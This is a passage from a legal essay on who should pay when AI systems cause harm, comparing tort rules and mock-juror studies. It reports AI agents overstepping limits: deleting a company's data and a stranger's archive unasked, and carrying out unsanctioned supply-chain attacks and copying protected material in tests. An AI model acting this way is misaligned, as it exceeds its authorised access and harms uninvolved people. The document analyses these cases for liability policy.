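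This would not help with dangers that an update introduces. The developer at least knows when to look for them, because it decides when to release the update, but its customers may not. If a hospital spends March checking a diagnostic model and the developer changes the model in April without notice, the hospital's knowledge is out of date through no fault of its own.

### A duty to test

The most direct answer to deliberate ignorance is constructive knowledge, which treats people as knowing what they ought to have found out. American parents, for example, may already be liable if they should have known that a child needed controlling. A similar rule for developers would put the coding-agent company that ran no tests in the same position as the one that ran ten thousand.

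It is harder to say how much testing is enough. Herbosch argues that no AI system will ever be free of errors and that each improvement tends to cost more than the last, so a developer may reasonably stop at some point. He adds that a single accuracy figure can be misleading. A program that reads scans can make fewer mistakes overall and still be worse for patients if more of its mistakes are missed tumours rather than false alarms. Test results also depend heavily on computing power, so a developer could easily satisfy a bare duty to test by running a test with too little computing power to find anything.

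A good test may be cheap to run once somebody has built it. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest successful attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9, though building the test network presumably cost far more. This is a reason for public bodies to build difficult tests and for the law to require developers to use them, especially as a small company could not build its own. A deployer could have a narrower duty to check its own setup. PocketOS, for example, could have checked what its key was able to delete, even though it could not have tested Claude for every weakness.

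Courts would have to be careful with hindsight, because after an accident the test that would have revealed the danger looks obvious. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected the cybersecurity test to hold "for a lot longer". If the specialists who designed that test did not foresee the result, a court should hesitate to find that an ordinary company ought to have known what its system could do. A rule based on constructive knowledge will therefore leave victims without compensation when no reasonable test would have predicted the harm.

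### Safe harbours and strict liability

Under Rachum-Twaig's proposal for presumed negligence, developers would be expected to monitor their machines instead of predicting what they will do. A company that neglected the monitoring, emergency brakes and repairs that *Whose Robot Is It Anyway* calls for would be presumed negligent. One that took these precautions would have a safe harbour, meaning that it would be immune from product liability and a victim would have to prove actual negligence, although the monitoring records might make that easier.

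How much this would achieve depends partly on how fast the harm happens. The PocketOS agent did its damage in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to use an emergency brake. AISI's agents acted over a sustained period, so a good monitor might have caught them. A drawback of the safe harbour is that some victims who would have won a product liability claim would lose in negligence.

Strict liability would remove the incentive to avoid testing, since the developer would pay for harm whether or not it had tested. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1992 that strict liability leads people to gather the right amount of information about their own risks. Rachum-Twaig replies that with AI this information may be impossible to get. The developer may then know no more than the victim, and liability would only discourage useful work.

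That reply was stronger in 2020 than it is now. Testing by AISI and others has revealed a good deal about what models can do, though it cannot reveal everything. When a risk cannot be measured, a developer that expects to pay for accidents may release its model more slowly, or to fewer customers at first. This would delay some benefits, but it is a sensible response to the uncertainty.

The rule for wild animals would need some changes to cover new models, because a new model's abilities, unlike a tiger's, may be unknown to everyone. The American rule also requires that the animal belong to a category likely to cause injury unless restrained, and a victim might be unable to prove this about a model without precedent. A closer comparison would be a traveller who brings home an animal that no zoologist has studied. The animal may turn out to be harmless, but the traveller chose to bring it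 and can cage it until he knows more, while his neighbours had no say.

Herbosch also sees a case for strict liability, because victims usually cannot protect themselves by behaving differently. But he worries that developers would pay for all the harm their systems do while receiving only part of the benefit. A safer car, for example, protects people who never paid for it. He therefore suggests that society could carry some of the cost through compulsory insurance or subsidies. Rachum-Twaig, however, doubts that anyone can set a fair premium for harms nobody can foresee. Insurers could still charge more to developers that refuse to test their systems.

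### Reporting incidents

When thousands of customers use the same model, a lawsuit that ends three years after an accident comes too late to warn most of them. If companies had to report incidents, customers could learn of the danger much sooner. Rachum-Twaig would require companies that monitor their robots to inform potential victims of danger. That suits a household robot, whose potential victims mostly live with it. The potential victims of a popular AI agent could be almost anyone, so it would make more sense for companies to report to a public body that can warn other developers and deployers.

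Some organizations already publish such reports voluntarily. AISI disclosed its own incident, and in September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A company that gives the model wide access to its systems after that report cannot easily claim that an attack was a surprise. Anthropic, however, took two months to report the false murder tip in Philadelphia.

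If liability depends on what a company knew, the company has a reason not to report voluntarily, because every report is evidence of its knowledge. Strict liability weakens that reason, since the company would have to pay for later accidents regardless of what it knew. But a report might still reveal carelessness or frighten customers, so a reporting duty would need a deadline and a penalty for missing it.

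## How would each rule divide responsibility for the same harm?

The rules are easier to compare when applied to a single accident. Suppose a small marketing firm uses an AI agent to manage its files. A freelance designer working for the firm tells the agent to "clear out anything we don't need". One of the firm's clients has given it access to a shared drive, which also holds the archive of a photographer who has never dealt with the firm. The agent deletes the archive, and the photographer loses $100,000.

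The company that built the agent is the developer, the firm is the deployer and the designer is the user. In this example, the photographer and the client both took ordinary care. Courts disagree about whether data counts as property, but this court treats the deletion as property damage. If it treated the deletion as only a financial loss, several of the claims below might fail immediately.

The case has two versions. In the first, the developer's tests before release showed the agent deleting files without being told to, and the developer kept the reports to itself. In the second, the developer ran sensible tests and found no such deletions.

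### Five rules applied

Under the scienter rule, the reports help the photographer only if the developer is the agent's keeper. A developer that runs the agent on its own computers is arguably its keeper, and would owe her $100,000 if it had the reports and nothing if it did not. An American court would also require the tendency to be abnormal, so the developer might escape liability if most agents delete files unasked. If the firm is the keeper, she gets nothing in either version, because the firm never saw the reports.

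If the law classed the agent as a dangerous species, its keeper would owe the full amount with or without the reports. Pinchas Huberman's *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* rejects this comparison, partly because some machines, such as self-driving cars, will probably be safer than the people they replace. A program that tidies files is hard to compare to a tiger, but an agent that can delete other people's records is a better candidate.

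Negligent supervision depends on which precautions were worth taking. Suppose the agent could have had an approval step that required a person to confirm each large deletion. The step would cost $2,000 a year in staff time and cut the yearly chance of a $100,000 loss from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected loss would fall from $5,000 a year to $1,000, a saving of $4,000. Under Learned Hand's formula, leaving out the step would be negligent because it costs less than it saves.

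However, this calculation assumes that someone knew, or should have known, that the chance was 5 per cent. The step prevents four-fifths of the losses, so it is worth $2,000 only if the yearly chance without it is above 2.5 per cent. The developer could see from its reports that it was. A firm that reasonably put the chance at 1 per cent would have expected the step to save only $800, so it would not be negligent for omitting it. Without the reports, the developer may have the same defence, in which case the photographer would bear the loss. She would also bear it if the firm had added the step and the agent had deleted her archive anyway.

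Under vicarious liability, the firm would pay in both versions if a court can treat the deletion as a wrong. A careful human assistant with the same instruction would have asked before deleting a stranger's photographs.

Product liability applies to the developer. With the reports, the photographer would have good evidence that the risk was foreseeable, and she could point to the approval step as a safer design. Without the reports, she would have to prove that reasonable testing would have revealed the danger.

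| Rule | Who pays if the developer had the reports | Who pays if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Scienter rule | The developer if it is the keeper, otherwise nobody | Nobody |
| Dangerous-species rule | The keeper | The keeper |
| Negligent supervision | The developer, and the firm if it should have known the risk | Probably nobody |
| Vicarious liability | The firm | The firm |
| Product liability | Probably the developer | Probably nobody |

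The reports make no difference under the two rules that reliably compensate the photographer. If the firm is the keeper or employer, it pays $100,000, while a developer that hid a known fault may pay nothing. The firm could try to recover the money under its contract with the developer, but developers usually write those contracts.

### Who is the employer?

The table simplifies vicarious liability by treating the firm as the employer, but the rule's supporters disagree about whether that is right. For Lior, the employer, or "principal", is whoever is best able to monitor, supervise and guide the AI. She also considers choosing whoever sent the AI on the task, which here might mean the designer. She thinks this suits AI less well because an AI system serves its principal continuously, whereas a human agent may do only a single job.

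Lior opposes statutes that name the principal in advance, because control varies from case to case. She expects control to lie mostly with designers and manufacturers while a technology is new, and to shift towards owners and operators as its use spreads. In one of her examples, a security robot runs over a small child in a shopping centre's car park. The centre is the principal if it chose the robot's route and could monitor it. The designer is also a principal if it already knew about the malfunction and had not updated the software, and the child's family can then claim the full amount from either. By the same reasoning, the marketing firm would be liable alone unless the developer had reports, in which case they would be liable together.

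This improves on the simpler version because the developer's knowledge affects who shares the damages but not whether the photographer is compensated. The drawback is that neither company would know before a trial whether it was the principal, so both might insure against the same loss. Lior replies that there are only a few candidates, and that choosing between them should cost no more than deciding whether someone was negligent.

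An employer can in theory recover damages from a careless employee, but nobody can recover them from an AI system. Lior concludes that the principal's liability is technically its own and not vicarious. The difference could matter to the firm because an insurance policy may cover only one kind of liability.

*Governing AI Agents* raises a different doubt about the employment model, which is that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret. The marketing firm cannot offer its agent a bonus for caution or threaten to sack it. But it can restrict what the agent can delete, and liability gives the firm a reason to do so.

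Huberman would limit vicarious liability to cases where the machine's outward behaviour would count as a tort if a person did it. This test, like Ryan Abbott's standard for computers, compares the machine with a careful person, so nobody has to examine the software. Huberman accepts that treating the machine as an actor is a legal fiction. He thinks courts can use the fiction without deciding whether machines have intentions, because tort law judges conduct against an objective standard and does not measure blameworthiness.

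The harm must also be a characteristic risk of the machine's task. Huberman takes this requirement from employment cases such as *Ira S. Bushey*, in which a seaman turned wheels on the wall of a drydock and his ship fell against the dock. He had no business reason to touch the wheels. His employer was still liable, because seamen often crossed the dock drunk and such damage was a risk of employing them. Deleting the wrong files is a characteristic risk of clearing out files, so the photographer would win.

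The victim might lose if the accident had been more unusual. Huberman imagines a car that experiments with saving energy, starts its engine in a garage to recharge its battery and kills a passenger with carbon monoxide. He thinks this may fall outside the risks of driving. Lior would hold the principal liable, because in her view an AI system does nothing on its own account. Lior's position seems better here, since victims of unusual accidents are also the least likely to recover damages under other rules.

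Huberman does not decide whether the "deployer" who pays should be the machine's user or the company that distributes it. He regards this as a question of policy. It is the main question in the photographer's case because the answer determines whether the firm or the developer owes $100,000.

### Who pays the AI's share?

When several parties are at fault, a court has to divide the damages among them. Suppose a jury assigns 40 per cent of the fault to the AI, 30 per cent to the developer, 20 per cent to the firm and 10 per cent to the designer. Since the AI owns nothing, nobody has to pay its share unless the law makes someone else pay it.

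Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage. The photographer would collect $60,000 and bear the remaining $40,000 herself. The law could avoid this by spreading the AI's share among the others in proportion to their fault, or by assigning it to one of them:

| Treatment of the AI's 40 per cent | Developer | Firm | Designer | Photographer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncollectable | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
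| Spread in proportion | $50,000 | $33,333 | $16,667 | $100,000 |
| Assigned to the firm | $30,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Assigned to the developer | $70,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the photographer can collect the whole $100,000 from any one defendant, who can then claim contributions from the others. This saves her from pursuing each of them, but the defendants still have to settle who ultimately bears the AI's share. Many American states mix the two systems, for example by imposing joint liability only on defendants above a certain percentage of fault.

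The difference matters most when a defendant has no money. If the designer is penniless and liability is several, the photographer recovers $50,000 instead of $60,000. If liability is joint and several and the AI's share is spread among the defendants in proportion to their fault, the developer and the firm would normally cover the designer's $16,667 as well as their own shares. If they divided that amount three to two, matching their relative fault, the developer would pay $60,000 in total and the firm $40,000.

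How the law treats the AI's share also affects what defendants argue at trial. If the share is uncollectable, each percentage point the developer shifts from itself to the AI saves it $1,000, and the photographer loses that amount. If the share is spread in proportion among the defendants, blaming the AI still helps the developer, but the other defendants pay for it. The developer would cut its bill from $50,000 to $40,000 by persuading the jury to assign 50 per cent to the AI and only 20 per cent to itself. If the law assigns the AI's share to the developer, the developer owes $70,000 either way, so it gains nothing by blaming the AI.

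Assigning the AI's share to the developer makes most sense when the agent's training caused the deletion, and to the firm when the cause was the access it gave the agent. Spreading the share among the parties avoids having to decide the cause, but it makes the designer, a freelancer who could hardly have influenced the agent's behaviour, pay another $6,667. If the jury has already counted each party's own carelessness, whoever pays the AI's share pays without fault, so the choice between these rules is about strict liability.

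Courts avoid this problem with animals by never assigning the animal a share of the fault. A judge could likewise tell the jury to divide 100 per cent of the fault among the people and companies behind the AI.

### Making the manufacturer pay what is left

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, give an economic argument for "manufacturer residual liability", a rule that makes the manufacturer pay when neither the operator nor the victim was negligent. If only one of them was negligent, that party bears the loss. If both were, the legal system's negligence rule determines whether the operator bears the loss, the victim bears it or they split it. Parisi states explicitly in *Liability or no liability?* that the manufacturer pays even when the robot had no defect.

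Their model represents the total social cost of using a robot as:

(wz/r) × p(x, y) × L + wx + zy + r

Here w and z measure how much the operator and the victim engage in their activities, and x and y measure how much care they take. The probability p falls as they take more care, L is the loss from an accident, and r is the manufacturer's spending on research. Because the expected loss is divided by r, doubling research spending halves the expected loss if nothing else changes. Research spending is best when another dollar would reduce expected losses by exactly a dollar. In the model, this means wz × p(x, y) × L / r² = 1.

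Under this rule, the operator and the victim each have a reason to take reasonable care, because doing so lets them avoid bearing the loss. If both take care, the manufacturer is liable for every remaining accident, so it has to weigh the whole expected loss against the cost of research. Its liability also raises the price of dangerous robots. *Robotic Torts* (Guerra, Parisi and colleagues, 2024) argues that this could drive unsafe technology out of the market.

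In the photographer's case, the developer would pay $100,000 if the firm and the designer had used the agent carefully, whether or not the developer had the reports. But if the firm should have added the approval step, the firm would bear the whole loss under the residual rule, and the developer would pay nothing even if it had hidden the reports. Guerra and colleagues allow for ordinary product liability when a robot malfunctions, and the photographer would need it to recover from the developer. Their rule can also be harsh on victims. If the photographer had neglected to make a cheap backup and everyone else had been careful, she would get nothing.

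The model assumes that a human operator has some control, even if only by carrying out maintenance or heeding warnings. It excludes robots that need no human involvement, and an AI agent that a firm leaves running for weeks is close to that. The operator's care makes little difference in such a case, so there is more reason to hold the manufacturer liable, but the model does not prove that the manufacturer should be liable.

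### Tracing fault through a graph

A court needs evidence to assign percentages of responsibility. Mukherjee and Chang propose organising that evidence in an "Operational Agency Graph", a diagram in which people, companies and AI systems are points and arrows show how each influenced the next. An arrow might represent designing a system, instructing it or choosing to use it. Each arrow is weighted, for example as heavy, moderate or light, according to whether the act gave the system a harmful goal, how foreseeable the harm was, and whether the safeguards were reasonable.

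In their main example, a user asks an agent for a market report. To write it, the agent creates other agents, which copy protected material. The developer's own test reports had identified such copying as the system's most efficient method, and its safeguards were weak, so the developer's arrow is heavy. A user who innocently requested the report has a light arrow, while one who told the agent to bypass a competitor's access restrictions has a heavy one. The arrow between the agent and its helpers adds no fault, but it helps show that the copying followed from the developer's choices.

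Mukherjee and Chang also apply the graph to an accident in October 2023, when a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi's software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. They give heavy weight to Cruise's design because other companies had designed their cars to stop after a collision. Their analysis concentrates on Cruise and its software, but a court dividing the damages would also have to consider the driver who hit her first.

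In the photographer's case, the developer would bear heavy responsibility if it had the reports. The firm might bear moderate responsibility because it gave the agent access to the drive, and the designer would bear little. The AI would bear none, so the jury would have to attribute the AI's 40 per cent to people and companies.

These weights can be converted into dollars only after someone assigns each a number. If heavy counts as 3, moderate as 2 and light as 1, the developer pays $50,000, the firm $33,333 and the designer $16,667, which happens to match the proportional split. If they count as 5, 3 and 1, the developer pays about $55,556 and the designer about $11,111. Mukherjee and Chang leave the choice of numbers to the judge or jury and would accept other scales. The graph is therefore more useful for deciding whose conduct needs explaining than for dividing damages.

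### Putting a number on blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer an exact formula, but it measures something else. They define a person's degree of blameworthiness for an outcome as a number from 0 to 1. The starting point is how much more likely the person's act, a, made the outcome, φ, than some alternative act, a′, would have done:

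δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

The probabilities are those the person assigned before acting, provided they were reasonable. Only alternatives that affect the particular outcome count. Someone who could have given one of six people a better chance of survival is not blameworthy for the deaths of the other five if they would have died anyway.

The formula then makes an allowance for cost, because people do not usually blame a man for refusing to give up his own life to save someone else's:

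db(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

Here c is the expected cost of an act, and N is a number larger than the cost of any available act. The larger N is, the less a high cost reduces blame. The person's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value of db across all alternatives.

Suppose the marketing firm knew that the yearly chance of a loss was 5 per cent and ran the agent without the approval step. The step would have lowered the chance by four percentage points, so δ is 0.04. It would have cost $2,000, and if N is $20,000, the allowance for cost reduces the figure by a tenth, to 0.036. The firm could also have avoided the risk entirely by not using the agent. If this would have cost $10,000 a year, the value for that alternative is 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025. The firm's degree of blameworthiness is the higher figure, 0.036. If the firm had reasonably believed that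 the chance was only 0.5 per cent without the step and 0.1 per cent with it, its degree of blameworthiness would be 0.0036.

The photographer's $100,000 appears nowhere in this calculation. With the same probabilities and costs, the firm would be just as blameworthy if her archive had been worth $100. It would also be just as blameworthy if the agent had happened to delete nothing, since the formula uses only what the firm believed beforehand. Another firm that took the same risk and was lucky would have the same score, but it would owe nobody compensation. (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causing the outcome as a separate ingredient of moral responsibility.)

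The scores of different people also don't have to add up to 1. If the developer and the firm each score 0.036, multiplying their scores by the $100,000 loss would give the photographer a total of $7,200. A court could divide the damages equally because the two scores are equal, but it would need another rule to set the damages at $100,000. A keeper who had no better alternative would score 0 but might still have to pay the full amount under strict liability.

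The formula could also produce a score for the AI agent if someone specified its beliefs, its alternatives and their costs. That score would not show that the agent deserved blame, because the formula contains no test of moral agency.

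## Whom do people blame when an AI causes harm?

A judge can stop jurors from assigning fault to an AI, but cannot control whether they shift that blame to the developer, the user or even the victim. Researchers have studied this by asking ordinary people to judge invented accidents. The results help predict how juries may behave, but they cannot show who deserves blame. Such predictions matter mostly in the United States, because English judges decide nearly all negligence claims without a jury.

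### Dividing fault with the AI on the list

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 Americans online to act as mock jurors. They registered their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Each participant judged two of four cases. In every case someone lost $100,000, and none of the parties in court had meant to cause the loss:

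- A fan made fake recordings of an influencer's voice, one of them with an AI tool, and a scammer used a recording to convince her husband that she was a kidnapping victim.
- A man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast, and ended up in hospital.
- An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced long excerpts for other users.
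- A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his slow website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records from a server they shared.

After a short lesson in negligence law, the participants divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that developed and deployed the AI, and the AI itself.

Of the 190 participants who passed the reading checks for both of their cases, 69 (36 per cent) assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. Across all 389 individual judgments, participants assigned it some fault in 97, or about a quarter. The share was about 40 per cent for the leaked novel and 37 per cent for the deleted records, but 16 per cent for the fake kidnapping and 10 per cent for the diet plan.

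One participant gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for the deleted records because it had not checked with anyone first. Another gave it 35 per cent, but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to. Some of the blame people give an AI may therefore be criticism of the company.

When participants thought one party had more of a duty or ability to prevent the harm than another, they usually assigned that party at least as much of the fault as the other.

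### Where the AI's share went

In the second phase, Nguyen and colleagues told the participants that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three parties. They called it "blame leakage" when the AI's share went to the victim or the user instead of the company.

Three participants who judged the leaked novel show how they measured it. All three had started with the same percentages:

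| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Juror A afterwards | 10 | 55 | 35 | none |
| Juror B afterwards | 12 | 47 | 41 | none |
| Juror C afterwards | 25 | 30 | 45 | none |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. Juror B increased everyone's share in proportion. Juror C increased the victim's and the user's shares and reduced the company's.

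Whether Juror B's blame leaked depends on the baseline. Let a be the AI's original share, and let D₁ and D₂ be the company's share before and after. The two measures are:

Absolute leakage = a − (D₂ − D₁)

Proportional leakage = 100 × D₁ / (100 − a) − D₂

Under the absolute measure, the company should take the AI's entire share, and any part it doesn't take is leakage. Under the proportional measure, everyone's share should grow at the same rate, and leakage is only the amount by which the company's share falls short of that growth. Juror B's leakage is 8 points on the absolute measure and roughly zero on the proportional one. Juror C's is 25 points on the absolute measure and about 17 on the proportional one.

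This is why the results vary so widely. Ignoring very small changes, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73 per cent) on the absolute measure, and in 26 of 95 (27 per cent) on the proportional measure. The proportional measure excludes two judgments that had given the AI all the fault, which left no other shares to scale up. In most of the remaining cases, the company took roughly its proportional share or more, but not everything the AI had lost. Anyone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as an employer does for an employee will prefer the higher figure. The lower figure is better evidence that people actively shifted blame away from the company, though it rests on only 26 judgments.

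The leakage can cost the victim a lot of money. If the law reduces damages by the victim's own share of fault, the author of the novel could claim $90,000 under Juror A's verdict but only $75,000 under Juror C's. If the editor has no money and each defendant owes only its own share, the author could collect $55,000 from the company under Juror A's verdict and $30,000 under Juror C's.

Some of this leakage may be reasonable. In the kidnapping and diet cases, which account for about 25 of the 97 judgments, the company had not helped to cause the harm, so participants had little reason to give it the AI's share of the blame. Every case also included a careless victim, such as a shop owner who had ignored two emails recommending backups. A blameless victim, such as a careful pedestrian, would presumably receive less blame. No group divided the fault a second time without hearing about the AI's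 legal status, so some of the changes may be due to participants having second thoughts.

The instruction also did not specify who should answer for the AI. One participant reached a conclusion unprompted: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." Where the law makes the company responsible, a judge could tell jurors so directly, but the experiment did not test whether this would stop the leakage.

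### Telling jurors what their percentages cost

Jurors who know how the law turns fault into money might adjust their percentages to get the result they want. In the third phase, participants divided the fault again while a calculator showed what each party would owe or receive. A third of them learned only gradual rules, under which one more percentage point of fault makes a small difference. The others learned one rule with a sharp threshold. Some, for example, learned that a victim gets nothing if they have any fault, or if they have at least 50 per cent. Others learned that a company could have to pay the user's share too, either if it had any fault or only if it had at least 51 per cent.

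Few participants crossed a threshold. It happened in 10 of 258 judgments by people who had learned the relevant rule, and in 3 of 131 by people who had not. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself. Together they increased the share of verdicts on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.6.

Those who moved a share of fault across the threshold did not mention the money at stake. One reduced a victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to save his claim, and called it a small adjustment. Another raised a company's fault from 10 to exactly 51 per cent, assuming that the company had promised to keep a manuscript safe, although the case description contained no such promise.

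Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors are unlikely to invent fault by a company so that a victim gets paid, but the evidence is fairly weak. For the 51 per cent rule, the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall in favourable verdicts to a rise of about 15 points. The participants also did not know whether the user could pay, so they had less reason to make the company pay the user's share as well as its own. Real jurors may guess that a software company has more money than a restaurant owner.

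They propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. This would help a victim when blame shifts to a user with no money, as long as the jury still finds the company partly at fault. It would not help in the 23 judgments where blame shifted only to the victim.

The participants were also unlike a typical jury. All had a university degree and experience with online studies, and each worked alone from a one-paragraph description. Jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and then argue with one another, which might reduce or increase the leakage.

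### Human and automated drivers

Earlier experiments on self-driving cars suggest one reason people blame users. These experiments predate the wide use of AI agents, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked participants to assign blame when a car driven jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human, by about 17 points in one study and 13 in another. When the main driver was a machine, it received a blame score of 57 if its backup was human and 68 for the same mistake if its backup was another machine. Where available, these scores combined ratings of the car and its manufacturer,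 so the lower blame covered the company too. The difference did not appear in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might react too weakly to faults in partly automated cars, and that national safety rules might therefore work better than lawsuits.

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found the opposite bias. Each car in their study had a single driver, and participants blamed an automated driver somewhat more than a human for the same mistake. Participants thought the machines were more likely to make a mistake, so an expectation that machines drive better does not explain the extra blame. But participants who trusted automated cars more also blamed them more, so people may hold machines to a higher standard.

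The two results are compatible if people blame a machine heavily when it fails alone but less when a careless human is also involved. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Awad and colleagues found no extra blame for the machine when only the machine made a mistake.

People may also blame a human who had little chance to prevent the harm. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people blame drivers even when they could not reasonably have avoided a crash. Someone who supervises a machine for a long time tends to lose concentration and may need more time to take over than an emergency allows. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest operator absorbs blame much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A user who gives an AI agent a vague instruction and cannot follow what it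 does next is in a similar position.

### The wish to punish a machine

Danaher's retribution gap depends on people wanting to punish robots that cannot deserve it. Lima, Cha and colleagues tested this in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020). They asked 3,315 Americans to read about harm that an AI program, a robot or a human had caused in medicine or war. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average wish to punish was 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. Yet participants rated the machines' awareness of what they had done at only 0.54 on average, compared with 1.92 for the humans.

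Participants wanted to punish machines, but most doubted that punishment would deter a machine or give it what it deserved. They also opposed letting machines own assets, which a machine would need to pay damages, or have physical independence, which Lima and colleagues treat as a condition for criminal punishment.

Participants thought a machine could learn from its mistakes, so by "punish" they may have meant something like retraining. But those who believed more strongly that it could learn did not want more punishment, which counts against this explanation. Responses also varied a good deal around the average, and many participants wanted no punishment for the machine at all.

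Participants also held manufacturers, supervisors and others responsible. They rated each party separately, so they could blame the machine without blaming anyone else less. The mock jurors had to make their percentages add up to 100, as juries often do, so every point they gave the AI reduced someone else's share.

Questionnaires may exaggerate how much people want to punish a robot. In two online studies by Lee, Ruijten and Frank (2021), people who watched videos of a robot were sometimes willing to punish it, but in a laboratory study people were unwilling to blame or punish it.

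Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found that people blamed a robot less when its decision led to harm than when it did not, whereas worse outcomes tend to make people blame humans more. They blamed a company about as much as an individual. If jurors reacted to AI the same way, they might blame it less as the injury became more serious.

### Comparing AI with children and animals

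No published experiment appears to compare the blame people assign to an AI system, a child and an animal for the same harm. The closest is a survey in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), in which 975 Americans rated 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a toddler, a cat and a corporation.

Psychologists often divide people's perception of minds into agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. In a 2007 study, people rated a social robot's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, but rated its experience about the same as a dead person's. A newer survey found a similar imbalance. Participants rated the agency of Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, about the same as a toddler's, and ChatGPT's experience about the same as a rock's.

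The survey also asked how wrong it would be for each thing to harm a person, and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. On the combined score, a Tesla with Full Self-Driving software scored about the same as a chimpanzee, ChatGPT about the same as a cat, and a robot vacuum cleaner about the same as a crab. Only adult humans and corporations scored higher than the chimpanzee, so the toddler scored below it.

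These scores are a poor guide to how a jury would treat a child or an animal, because participants were not judging a particular accident. They may also have been thinking partly of an AI's owner or maker. Perceived agency and experience explained only about a tenth of the variation in how responsible people held the AI systems. Cicero scored highest for agency but near the bottom for responsibility. The car may have scored highly for responsibility because a car can kill someone.

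Evidence is mixed on whether people blame an AI more when they see it as having a mind. PLOS's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024) describes experiments in which people blamed AI systems more if the systems seemed to have human-like minds. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link, but they asked participants about minds in the AI systems they used in daily life, not in the AI involved in the case.

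People's intuitions about owners also resemble the rules for keepers. *Children hold owners responsible when property causes harm* (2018) reports that children aged three to seven thought an owner should apologise for harm the owner's property had caused, even if they did not believe the owner had allowed it. *The Moral Standing of Created Agents* (2026) found that adults were more likely to say an artificial agent belonged to its inventor when it caused harm than when it did good. Jurors may therefore readily accept a rule that holds a company responsible for harm its AI causes, but the leakage suggests they will not always apply it unless the judge tells them to.

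## Have courts and legislatures adopted any of these rules for AI?

As of December 2026, lawmakers in England, the United States and the European Union have mostly relied on negligence and product liability for AI. None appears to have enacted an AI rule openly based on the law on children, incapacitated adults or animals. But some of their rules have effects similar to that law's, and some failed proposals resembled it more closely.

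### England and Wales

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) is a panel of judges, lawyers and academics that explains how English private law applies to new technology. Its chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as an appeal judge in *Dunnage v Randall* refused to lower the standard of care for a man with paranoid schizophrenia. The UKJT's final Legal Statement on harm caused by AI, published on July 7, 2026, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately and concludes that England does not need a special liability regime for AI. The statement does not bind courts, but judges are likely to find it persuasive, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

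The UKJT defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", meaning that its outputs are hard to predict, its reasoning is opaque and its users have limited control over it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI & liability* (2026) reports that the UKJT's draft of January 2026 said English private law had "never previously needed to address the capability of autonomy" except in humans. This overlooks animals such as the Henleys' horses, which were also unpredictable, opaque and hard to control. Parliament addressed harm done by animals in the Animals Act 1971, which courts still apply. Deka Chambers' *Liability Decision in O'Connell v Ministry of Defence* (2025) describes a case in which a horse threw a novice rider. The judge rejected her allegations of negligence and then had to consider strict liability under the Act separately.

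According to law firms' summaries, the final statement compares the developer of an AI that criminals misuse to a knife manufacturer. The summaries mention no comparison with animals or with children who cause harm. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that a knife manufacturer is not generally liable when a criminal stabs someone, because the criminal's decision breaks the chain of causation. A developer would likewise not be liable for most misuse, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse.

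The statement rejects vicarious liability for AI because an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot commit a tort for which someone else could be liable. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. In the example of the photographer's deleted archive, an English court would therefore not make the marketing firm pay merely because the deletion would have been negligent if a human assistant had done it. Adopting Huberman's legal fiction would require a new statute or a judge willing to develop the law.

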